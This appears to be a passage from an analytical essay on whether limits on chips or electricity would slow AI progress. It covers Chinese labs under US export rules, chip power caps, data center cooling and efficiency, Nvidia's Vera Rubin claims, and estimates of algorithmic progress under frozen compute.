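Chinese labs also had access to more chips than the export controls suggest. Until November 2026, US rules restricted where chips could be shipped but not who could use them, so a company in Shenzhen could legally rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm Omdia who thinks Chinese companies still train on the latest Nvidia chips, either by renting them overseas or by smuggling them in. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built a new model with thousands of smuggled chips. Nvidia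 said it had seen no evidence of this and called the claim far-fetched.

On November 19, the United States closed much of the rental route by requiring licenses for large amounts of overseas computing. Chinese companies had anticipated the rule and tried to rent capacity before it took effect (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026)). It is too early to see the rule's effect on models, but the first reports describe delays.

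Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, usually has a major release every six months. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. Moonshot already has strong reasons to be efficient, so its estimate presumably allows for the savings its researchers expect to find. If each release brought the same improvement as before, the company's progress would slow by half or more. However, the forecast comes from anonymous sources and deserves some caution, and Moonshot could make each release a larger improvement if it released less often.

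Z.AI's experience is more mixed. The new rule could delay GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, until 2027. Four days after the rule took effect, the company released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, better use of a small model partly made up for the lack of a large one. But Z.AI must have developed the design before the rule took effect, so the design was at most a response to earlier shortages.

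DeepSeek is short of computing power to serve users as well as to train models. In mid-November it began to cut off free users who exceeded a daily quota, some of them after less than two hours, and lowered the maximum message length to about 40,000 characters. It also closed long conversations that had been inactive for a week, or in some cases for three days (Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026)). Users reported these limits before the new US rule took effect, so rising demand is a more likely cause than the rule. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, weekly use of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash grew from 15.8 trillion tokens in mid-September to 59.2 trillion in mid-November, the most of any model.

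V4.1 Flash shows why efficiency may not end a shortage. A cheaper model attracts more users, who can use more computing than the company saved. An industry insider told Yicai Global that DeepSeek may now have to choose between training, paying customers and free users. The company reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan in October, and investors expect it to spend most of the money on computing.

The new rule may also bring more investment in Chinese chips. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who expect the rule to reduce access to chips in the short term and strengthen the incentive to develop domestic ones.

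### The remaining gap

Estimates of China's lag range from about three to nine months. In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang estimates that American labs are six to nine months ahead and that the United States has roughly seven times as much computing power as China. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best public American models. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between the best open models, most of them Chinese, and the best closed ones. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that the new restrictions could widen the lag to as much as nine months.

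We can roughly estimate how much of the gap in computing power Chinese labs have made up. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, a country with a seventh of the leader's computing power and equally good algorithms would be 8.6 months behind (log 7 ÷ log 15 of a year).

| Actual lag | Share of the computing gap made up |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 65% |
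| 6 months | 30% |
| 9 months | none |

The shares would be smaller if algorithms are now improving faster. Epoch AI's best guess is that they improve 10× a year. With fivefold annual growth in computing, effective compute would then grow 50-fold a year. A sevenfold difference in computing would equal only six months of progress, so a six-month lag would mean that Chinese labs had made up none of the difference.

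These shares probably overstate the effect of scarcity. National totals may not count computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, and they don't show how much each lab devotes to training. Distillation and published American research also help Chinese labs catch up. Scarcity could therefore have led to only small efficiency gains, even if the lag is just three months.

### What would carry over to a power limit

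DeepSeek's main savings would also help a developer that is short of electricity, because they come from doing fewer operations, which takes less power. Mixture of experts could be even more attractive under a power limit than under a chip limit, because V3 needs many chips to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory but uses only about 6% of those parameters for each token. The four-server limit on routing would be much less useful to a developer with fast links between servers.

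DeepSeek has published its methods, so other developers can use them whether or not they face a power limit. The methods are now part of the efficiency gains that would happen without a shortage, and only further savings could offset a future one.

Chinese labs also learned from the research, and probably the model output, of American labs that had no shortage of chips. Under a limit on the whole industry, no developer would have the computing to train much larger models for others to learn from, and distillation could only spread the capabilities that the leading models already had. A power limit in one country would be closer to the Chinese case, since developers there could still rent computing abroad and learn from foreign models. They would also risk facing a rule like the one that took effect in November.

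A chip shortage and a power limit give researchers much the same incentive to make algorithms more efficient, so the Chinese record is a reasonable guide to how hard they would try if power were scarce. It is a poor guide to hardware, because plentiful electricity gave Huawei a reason to accept worse performance per watt, whereas a power limit would reward chip designers for improving it.

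## How much more computing each watt can yield

Huawei could make up for weaker chips by using more electricity, but operators under a power limit have to get more computing out of each watt. Within weeks or months, they can change how their existing chips run. Better cooling and power delivery usually require construction. Better chips take years to design, manufacture and install.

### Running chips below top speed

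A chip uses energy each time its transistors switch on or off. The power this takes rises with the clock frequency (the number of cycles per second) and with the square of the voltage:

power ∝ frequency × voltage²

Transistors need a higher voltage to switch faster, so near top speed a little extra performance takes a lot of extra power. If an operator lowers both frequency and voltage by 10%, the chip does up to 10% less work but draws 27% less power, so each operation takes 19% less energy.

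Slowing a chip down reduces the energy it uses per operation only up to a point. Below a minimum voltage, transistors no longer switch reliably. Chips also use some power that doesn't depend on clock speed, for memory and for current that leaks through transistors even when they are off. A very slow chip spreads this constant power over less work, so the energy per operation rises again.

Operators often set a cap in watts, and the chip slows its clock to stay under it. In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) tested caps from 200 to 700 watts on Nvidia's H100 and H200, which have the same peak arithmetic speed but different memory. On large matrix multiplications, which keep the arithmetic circuits busy, each extra 100 watts above 500 made the chips only about 10% faster. Capping a chip at 500 watts instead of 700 therefore cuts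 its power by 29% and its speed by about 17%, so it does about 16% more work per watt.

For a whole data center, that gain may disappear. Ujeniya and colleagues measured only the AI chips, but ordinary processors and networking keep drawing power when those chips slow down. By Epoch AI's ratios, each 700-watt chip comes with about 520 watts of other computing equipment. If that equipment's power draw stays the same, the cap reduces total power by only 16%, about as much as it reduces speed.

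A power cap slows a chip less when the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. This happens when it generates text for a few users at a time, because it has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token. The H100 kept its full memory speed even with a 200-watt cap, while the H200, whose faster memory needs more power, slowed down at 300 watts and below.

*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports tests of text generation on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. With a single request, the chips were as fast with a 400-watt cap as with a 600-watt one, but the lower cap saved little energy because they drew only about 420 watts without a tight cap. With a 300-watt cap, they ran 3.1 times slower, and the system used 2.5 times as much energy per token. When four requests arrived each second, the system used the least energy per token with the 300-watt cap, but only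 4% less than with the 400-watt cap. The best cap depends on the load, and setting it slightly too low can waste far more energy than the best cap would save.

### Power that operators reserve but don't use

Caps are more useful for reducing the power that operators reserve for each chip. If an operator reserves 600 watts for a chip that draws 420, it can't use the other 180 watts elsewhere. Data centers have traditionally reserved enough power for every rack, or cabinet of servers, to run at its maximum at once. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that US data centers use only about half of their grid connection capacity, mainly because they need backup capacity and room for maintenance.

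In August 2026 Nvidia described MaxLPS, a system that monitors the power each rack draws and makes unused power available to other racks. In Nvidia's tests, it cut the power reserved for a GB200 rack of 72 chips from 125 to 90 kilowatts, and for a rack of the newer Vera Rubin chips from 136 to 101 kilowatts, without reducing output. With the same power, a site could therefore hold 39% more of the older racks or 35% more of the newer ones.

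These figures come from Nvidia, the seller, and the power-sharing software was still a preview version. Nvidia ran the tests on models serving users, whereas training keeps racks closer to their maximum draw and so leaves less unused power to share.

The benefit also depends on the type of limit. A grid connection limits how much power a site can draw at any moment, so the operator can run more chips on power it had reserved but not used. A legal cap on yearly energy use would leave much less to reclaim, because unused power wouldn't count toward the cap.

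MaxLPS is one of the clearer signs that scarce power has changed designs. Operators had little reason to reclaim unused capacity while they could ask for a larger grid connection. Even its name, short for Maximum Land Power Shell, refers to the limits of a site's land, power supply and building.

### Failures and idle machines

*Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* (Cawley, October 2026) reported Nvidia's estimate of how much of a data center's electricity goes into AI work. Nvidia had published the breakdown in August, for a site with a 100 MW supply.

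| Use of the supply, by Nvidia's estimate | Power |
|---|---|
| Cooling and other facility overhead | 20 MW |
| Losses in the racks | 10 MW |
| Failures, restarts and saving progress | 10 MW |
| AI work | 60 MW |

The example doesn't describe a named site, and Nvidia sells products that reduce these losses. Still, the first two rows are plausible, since they leave 70 MW for the servers and Epoch AI's ratios would leave 63 MW.

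Failures waste power because thousands of chips work on a training run together. When one breaks, the rest have to stop, go back to the last saved copy of the model (a checkpoint), and repeat the work done since. Saving more often reduces the work they repeat, but each save also takes time. Even if operators eliminated all of this waste, they would get a one-time gain of only 17% in AI work (70 ÷ 60).

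Idle machines are a larger problem for companies that serve users. Smith and colleagues assume that an AI server draws 20% of its rated power when idle. They expect training servers to run at 80% load on average, but expect servers that run finished models to average 20% in 2030. If power rises in a straight line with load, a server at 20% load draws 36% of its rated power and uses 1.8 times as much energy per unit of work as a fully loaded one. At 40% load, it would use 1.3 times as much.

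Companies keep spare machines running to handle surges in traffic, as Google does for Gemini. Under a power limit, a developer could run research experiments on these machines and interrupt the experiments when users need the capacity. This would require new scheduling software but no new hardware, so it is one of the quickest responses.

### Cooling and power delivery

Almost all the electricity that reaches a computer turns into heat, and removing that heat takes more electricity. A site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total power divided by the power that reaches the computers, shows how much room for improvement is left.

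| PUE | Power for computing from a 100 MW supply | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 66.7 MW | |
| 1.1 | 90.9 MW | 36% |
| 1.0 (the ideal) | 100 MW | 10% |

The industry's average PUE is still near the top row, at 1.52 according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), but large new sites often report 1.3 or less. The best sites have little left to gain, since the largest cloud companies' PUE has leveled off at around 1.1, according to Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues' *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025). AI developers mostly use large, new sites, so the 36% gain isn't available for most of their computing.

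Recent improvements come mainly from liquid cooling. Traditional data centers blow chilled air past the servers. With liquid cooling, coolant flows through metal plates attached to the chips and carries the heat to a second loop, which releases it outdoors. Liquid carries much more heat than the same volume of air, so the coolant can be fairly warm and still keep the chips at a safe temperature.

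Nvidia designed its Vera Rubin racks for coolant that arrives at 45°C. In many climates, outside air can cool the liquid back to that temperature, so the site rarely needs chillers, which work like large refrigerators and use a lot of power. Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* gives a PUE of 1.25 for Blackwell systems, which use air for about a fifth of their cooling, and 1.1 for Vera Rubin, which uses only liquid.

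PUE is usually a yearly average, but a grid connection limits a site's power at every moment. Cooling needs the most power on the hottest days, so operators have to reserve power for it or run fewer chips in hot weather. This is why Epoch AI uses a peak PUE of 1.4 for AI data centers. Nvidia suggests building sites so that computers can use the reserved power in cooler weather, but this requires larger electrical equipment and extra chips that sit idle in summer.

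The 10 MW of rack losses in Nvidia's example come from converting electricity and carrying it to the chips. The grid supplies alternating current at high voltage, but chips need direct current at about one volt, and each conversion loses some power as heat. Wires also lose power in proportion to the square of the current. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to deliver the same power, which cuts the loss in a given wire to a quarter. Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* proposes supplying racks with direct current at 800 volts. Most AI data centers distribute alternating current, but Nvidia planned to release a converter in late 2026 that would supply racks in existing buildings without changes to the building's electrical system.

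Better operations and cooling can together produce a substantial gain, but developers can make it only once. If a site fits in 35% more racks and cuts its peak PUE from 1.4 to 1.1, it can do about 1.7 times as much computing with the same power supply. Power capacity at the largest sites has been growing 2.3-fold a year, so this would make up for about eight months of missing growth.

Some of that gain would have come anyway. Uptime Institute describes the decline in average PUE as slow and predictable, with no sign of it speeding up as power became scarce, though many older facilities slow the decline. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that data center managers were more worried about power than before but still worried most about high costs.

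### What makes a chip more efficient

Chip designers have three main ways to get more work out of each joule: shorter numbers, less movement of data, and smaller transistors.

Multiplying 8-bit numbers takes much less energy than multiplying 16-bit ones, because the size of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. DeepSeek already used 8-bit arithmetic to train V3, and Blackwell chips can also work with 4-bit numbers.

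The Rubin chip can store a model's parameters in even less space, using a method explained in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, SemiAnalysis, 2026). Each parameter takes up 3 bits, which identify one of eight values in a small table. Each block of 512 parameters shares a table, and adding the table brings the total to 3.125 bits per parameter. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 1,094 gigabytes instead of about 1,488 in a common 4-bit format, so it would fit in the memory of about four Rubin chips instead of six. Whether the model stays as accurate depends on how well the eight values in each table match its parameters.

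Developers can't keep shortening numbers for long. They have already gone from 16 bits to about 3, and going to 1 bit would save only another factor of three. Models would probably lose accuracy before reaching 1 bit.

Fetching a number from memory can take far more energy than doing arithmetic with it. When Ujeniya and colleagues ran a test that kept the H200's memory busy, the memory drew about 220 of the chip's 550 watts. Designers reduce this energy use by placing memory very close to the processor and reusing each fetched number as often as possible. Rubin's memory can deliver data 2.8 times as fast as that of the latest Blackwell chips, so the chip's arithmetic circuits sit idle less.

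Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, and each new manufacturing generation lets designers fit more of them on a chip. Wiesner and colleagues argue that these gains are becoming harder and more expensive to achieve.

Some efficiency features go largely unused. Since 2020, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip half of a model's parameters if developers set two out of every four to zero. The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025) lists this among the sources of improvement in AI chips from 2012 to 2024. But according to Ibarra and colleagues, nobody used it, because it meant retraining the model. Rubin applies the same idea to a model's intermediate results, which requires no retraining, but Nvidia has published no data on how this affects accuracy.

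### Testing the tenfold claim for Vera Rubin

According to Epoch AI's data, chips become 30 to 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a tenfold gain takes seven to nine years. Yet Nvidia advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt for Vera Rubin as for Blackwell, which came out about two years earlier.

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips, reported a measurement that matches this claim. In its test, Vera Rubin generated ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt as a GB200 system when both ran DeepSeek's R1 model at the same speed for each user.

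Ibarra and colleagues compared CoreWeave's results with their own measurements of Blackwell systems. They found that CoreWeave had used GB200 results from 2025, when software for the chip was much less mature.

| Speed for each user | Rubin compared with GB200, 2025 software | Rubin compared with GB300, July 2026 software |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 100 tokens per second | under 3× at low speeds | about 2× |
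| 150 tokens per second | about 10× | between 2× and 4× |
| About 200 tokens per second | about 6× | about 4× |
| 300 tokens per second | not possible on GB200 | 5.4× |

The comparison with GB300, an improved version of Blackwell, is more useful to someone choosing a chip today. This comparison is only partly independent, because the Rubin figures still come from CoreWeave, which tested a pre-production rack. Rubin will probably improve as its software matures, as Blackwell did, but software often makes older chips more efficient too. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports that output per watt on DeepSeek's V4 model rose up to fivefold in one month.

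Even with current software, the gain depends heavily on how fast each user is served. A chip can process many users' requests together in a batch, reading each parameter from memory once for the whole batch. Larger batches produce more tokens in total, but each user waits longer. In one example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cuts a chip's total output to about a thirtieth, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

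This trade-off can make a modest improvement look enormous. Suppose a new chip uses the same power as the one in SemiAnalysis's example but runs any batch twice as fast. If users accept slow answers, both chips can run large batches, and the new one produces about twice as many tokens. If every user needs 260 tokens per second, the old chip can run only tiny batches, while the new one can run the larger batches that gave users of the old chip 130 tokens per second. Assuming a smooth curve between SemiAnalysis's two points, the new chip would then produce more than five times as many tokens as the old one, although it does only twice as many operations per watt.

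The gain also depends on which AI model the chips run. Nvidia reports that the GB300 produces up to 10 times as much output per megawatt as the previous generation with Kimi K2.6, and roughly 80 times as much with the larger Kimi K3. It also reports that Rubin achieves a gain of up to 30 times over the GB300 on a test that imitates AI agents writing code, at 160 tokens per second for each user. SemiAnalysis, which designed the test, had not yet reviewed that result.

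In 2024 Nvidia promised that Blackwell would run finished models up to 30 times as fast as the H100, and SemiAnalysis later found an even larger speedup. But if H100 servers use the same share of their power for overhead as newer ones, a GB200 rack does only about a third more 16-bit operations per joule. Most of the difference between the two gains came from using numbers with fewer bits, faster links between chips, and software.

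A developer with limited power can achieve the large multiples in tokens per megawatt if its users need fast answers. The multiples apply much less to training, where nobody is waiting for the next token and developers can use very large batches. Part of the increase in tokens per megawatt also comes from better software, which some forecasts already count as algorithmic progress.

### Output per megawatt as a selling point

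In its advertising, Nvidia now describes performance per watt as the most important measure of AI infrastructure and advises operators to track their revenue per megawatt. In September 2026, The Information's *How Nvidia Is Trying to Solve the Data Center Power Bottleneck* quoted Jensen Huang as saying that the company tracks every gigawatt of available land, power and buildings in the world.

This is good evidence that customers care about power, but weaker evidence that engineers designed the chips differently because of it. Chips were already improving by about a third a year before the shortage. Nvidia had announced Rubin by mid-2024, so it probably made many of the main design decisions before power became as scarce as it is now.

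Stronger evidence would be a chip designed to save power by giving up something else customers want. Rubin might be an example. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running one costs $3.57 an hour, compared with $2.36 for a GB300. Rubin's advantage is therefore smaller per dollar than per megawatt, as one would expect if customers had become willing to pay more to save power. But memory has also become more expensive, which could explain part of the higher cost.

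### How long better chips take to spread

A new chip doesn't reach its full efficiency until engineers adapt software to it. Programs written for the H100's generation did not run on Blackwell until engineers rewrote their core routines. Rubin can reuse Blackwell's routines, which should shorten the delay, but Ibarra and colleagues expect many of them to need rewriting for Feynman, the generation after Rubin.

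Under a freeze on power, operators could add better chips only by removing installed ones, very few of which would be old enough to retire. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers last five years on average, though they note reports of much shorter lives at some sites.

For example, if power use has grown 2.3-fold a year and servers last five years, more than half of a developer's power goes to chips less than a year old. In the first year of a freeze, retiring the oldest chips would free only about 2% of the power. If new chips are 1.4 times as efficient as the previous year's, the developer's average performance per watt would rise by only about 3%.

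The developer could speed this up by scrapping chips after three years. In the first year, it would replace chips that use about 18% of its power, and its average performance per watt would rise by about 20%. At Epoch AI's price of $15 million per megawatt for server racks, this would cost a 100 MW site about $265 million, a large but possible expense for the example site that earns $1 billion a year. According to Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), a third of data center operators already replace their servers every three years, though the survey covers all kinds of data centers.

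The building can cause a further delay. According to Nvidia's documentation, a Vera Rubin rack has to be cooled entirely by liquid and can require up to 227 kilowatts, compared with 145 for the GB200 rack that SemiAnalysis examined in 2025. An operator with an older building may need new pipes, pumps and electrical equipment before installing even one Vera Rubin rack.

Operators have to plan early to get the full benefit of 45°C coolant. Nvidia advises settling the cooling and power design before construction, because such systems are difficult to change later. Ibarra and colleagues assumed the same PUE for Rubin and Blackwell because most data centers have to cool many kinds of equipment and still need chillers. But many operators are already making the necessary changes. In Uptime Institute's survey, 52% said their facility had built or upgraded space for high-power equipment in the previous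 year.

### Physical limits

Wiesner and colleagues argue that computing hardware is approaching its physical limits and that large efficiency gains are therefore no longer realistic. They don't estimate how much more efficient hardware can become, and the answer depends on which limit one considers.

Thermodynamics sets the most basic limit. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. The H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation. Even if each operation had to erase 10,000 bits, the chip would use about 25,000 times the minimum. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but nobody knows how to build a practical chip that comes close to the limit.

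Current chip technology will run into other limits much sooner. For decades, designers made chips more efficient by lowering the voltage, which fell from 5 volts to about 1 volt by the mid-2000s. Because the energy of each switch is proportional to the square of the voltage, this cut it by a factor of about 25. Voltage has fallen much more slowly since then because a transistor needs enough of it to turn off properly. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs at least 0.06 volts for each tenfold cut in current, and it has to cut the current by a factor of many thousands to keep leakage from wasting a lot of power.

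Wires are another problem because thinner wires have more resistance, so shrinking them helps less than shrinking transistors. Heat also limits how closely designers can pack circuits together. Efficiency has kept rising despite these problems because chips use fewer bits per number and move less data, but using fewer bits can't double efficiency many more times.

These limits don't show when progress will stop, and chips have kept improving so far. In a power shortage of only two or three years, slow replacement of old chips would hold developers back more than the laws of physics would.

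## Whether algorithms improve when computing power stops growing

Under a freeze on power, better chips would add only a few percent to a developer's computing in the first year, and at most about a third a year after that. Most further growth in effective compute would have to come from better algorithms and data. On the background view, these keep improving at their old rate, but in the proportional-slowdown model of Whitfill and colleagues, their improvement slows along with compute growth. This disagreement affects the outcome more than any other. With frozen compute, AI would still advance quickly if algorithmic efficiency rose 10× a year, but would barely advance if it rose 1.2× a year.

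### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Most estimates come from records of released models. Researchers need each model's release date, capability score and estimated training compute, which many developers keep secret. The simplest method picks a level of capability and tracks how the least compute needed to reach it falls over time. With few models to compare, the results can be absurd. Epoch AI's newsletter points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240 million-fold in a year.

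Researchers can also fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and time. This uses more of the data but needs stronger assumptions. Ho and colleagues, for example, assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have made their estimated rate of progress up to nine times too high.

The newsletter collects these estimates, which mostly cover pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

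| Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model, data from 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Newer statistical model | 6× | 2–50× |
| Simpler regression in the same newer study | 20× | 7–40× |
| Least compute for a given score | 20× | 2–200× |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Later stages of training have become more important, and on some tests early reasoning models improved about as much as they would have from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Distillation inflates the estimates, because it doesn't help the leading developer build a more capable model with the same compute. Developers also tune their models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

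Epoch AI's own range of 2× to 50× a year reflects all these problems. A simpler comparison implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year, near the bottom of that range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on a test of general knowledge.

All these estimates come from years when compute was growing rapidly. Even a precise one couldn't show how much of the progress depended on that growth, so it wouldn't settle what happens under a power limit.

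### What past innovations cost to develop

One way to study whether algorithms improve when computing power stops growing is to look at how much compute researchers used to develop past improvements. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

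The totals were often tiny by current standards. The Transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. The 100 MW data center in the earlier examples could do that many in two seconds. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training compute because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers only had to test their speed.

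In Barnett's analysis, half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model that cost about $43,000 to train. Half would also have been possible under a cap that limited hardware to the power of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A freeze on power at today's level would leave the leading developers with far more compute than either cap.

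However, among innovations that needed a significant amount of training compute, the requirement has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median requirement will reach 10²⁴ operations in 2028, or about 12 hours of work for the 100 MW site. The site could do about 700 projects of median size that year, but only about seven five years later with the same compute.

That calculation assumes that later ideas really need more compute. But researchers may have used more only because they had more, and Barnett finds that the experiments with the most powerful hardware tended to use the most operations. Under a cap, researchers would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for ideas that take less compute to test. This is the scarcity view's argument applied to research itself. Barnett's data can't be used to test it because they come from a time when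 leading developers had plenty of compute.

Barnett also acknowledges that the totals include only published experiments, so they leave out most failures. They also omit much of the later work of checking that an innovation still helps in a large model. Both can take a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

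The list also excludes the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and all later stages of training. Barnett's evidence therefore suggests that good ideas would keep coming under a power limit, but it doesn't show how many of them developers would have enough computing power to test at full size. In addition, the list counts every innovation equally, although some are worth far more than others.

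### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute individual innovations save. They trained small language models, replaced modern components with older ones, and recorded how much more compute the models needed to predict text equally well. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

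The savings also overlapped. A small modern model needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the standard design before the Transformer, but multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7 times less. Forecasts that multiply many separately measured improvements can therefore be much too high.

Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the total to about 76×. But Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain of 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to two gains that depend on scale.

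The larger one is the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. A modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a low standard of prediction and 29 times less to reach a higher one. With the compute that developers typically used in 2017, the saving would have been about 77 times.

The other is a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. An influential 2020 study recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. In 2022, researchers showed that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The correction matters little for small training runs but a lot for big ones.

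Suppose one developer's compute had stopped growing in 2017 while other developers' kept growing about fourfold a year, giving them nearly 5,000 times as much by 2023. The table uses the figures and formulas of Gundlach and colleagues to show how much the same innovations would have helped each.

| Efficiency gain over an LSTM by 2023 | Compute frozen in 2017 | Compute kept growing |
|---|---|---|
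| Switching to the Transformer | 77× | 352× |
| Balancing model size and text | about 1× | 3.7× |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 2.6× |
| Total | about 200× | about 3,360× |

Both developers know the same methods. But after the Transformer's arrival in 2017, the developer with frozen compute improves its algorithmic efficiency by only 2.6×, or 17% a year, while the developer with growing compute improves its by 44×, or 88% a year. Measured in doublings, the freeze removes three quarters of the algorithmic progress, in addition to the lost growth in compute. By 2023, the two scale-dependent gains make up 88% of the growing developer's total gain, also measured in doublings.

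If this pattern continues, power limits would slow algorithmic progress substantially, as Gundlach and colleagues warn. But the 2023 figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments. The LSTM experiments used less than about 10¹⁷ operations, while typical training runs in 2023 used 1.3 × 10²², more than 100,000 times as many. Changing the difference between the slopes of the two designs' performance curves by 25% in either direction gives a total gain of between 485× and 35,860×. In each version they tried, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain.

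The work also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and includes no experiments on data. LSTMs might have done better at large scale if researchers had tuned them for as many years as Transformers.

A developer whose compute froze today would keep the gains it already gets from Transformers at its current scale, but would miss the further gains from larger runs and might also overlook some new methods. Reasoning training, for example, would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, but it became very valuable on models the size of GPT-4. Similarly, a method that only helps in runs of 10²⁸ operations could look useless to a developer limited to 10²⁶. Overlooking it would not hurt the developer at that scale, but the developer would fall further behind where it would have been without the limit.

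### Progress from better data

Recent history doesn't fit well with the idea that algorithmic progress comes mainly from scale. Epoch AI observed in its February 2026 newsletter that models had become more capable over the previous year without much growth in training compute. It considers better data the more likely explanation. Developers now filter and rewrite web text, pay experts to write examples, and build practice environments where models learn by trial and error. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on such data.

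*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an online essay, describes a small model called nanochat that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, about 1/600 of what GPT-2 cost seven years earlier. The essay roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to software tuned for particular chips and 8 to better data. On these guesses, algorithms and data together improved efficiency 40-fold, or about 1.7× a year, with data contributing more than algorithms. That rate is below most of the estimates for larger models, as one would expect if some gains depend on scale.

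If data are the main source of progress, a power limit would slow it less. Experts can write examples and engineers can build practice environments without a larger data center, and a developer that can't get more power might put more money into both. But developers also produce a lot of training data with their own models, which takes compute. As with distillation, the best of this data often comes from a larger model.

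The year 2025 is also a poor test of a freeze in computing power, because developers' total computing capacity kept growing quickly even if their final training runs hardly grew. Most research compute goes into experiments, so researchers could test more ideas about data and training than in 2024. Under a limit on total power, they could do so only by taking compute away from training runs or users.

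### Replacing experiments with researchers

When experiments are scarce, researchers can think harder about which ones to run. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and research compute. The table shows what happens if a developer has only a tenth of the research compute it would otherwise have, assuming labor and compute start out equally important.

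| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with the same staff | Labor needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (close substitutes) | 46% | 2.5× |
| 1 | 32% | 10× |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 10% | no amount is enough |

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected wages, staff numbers, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. If labor and compute are good substitutes, a company should shift strongly toward compute when it becomes cheaper relative to wages. Their equation is

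log(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

where σ is the elasticity. The price of compute fell steeply relative to wages, and companies increased their compute per employee by even more. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, the value in the table's top row.

They then tried a different assumption, that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. The relevant quantity is then the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of a full training run. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. This measure gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that labor can't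 replace experiments at all.

The two results differ because they assume different things about what research needs. If small experiments predict what will happen in large models, the elasticity of 2.58 is more realistic. If they often fail to predict it, as Paino's experience suggests, the estimate near zero is more realistic.

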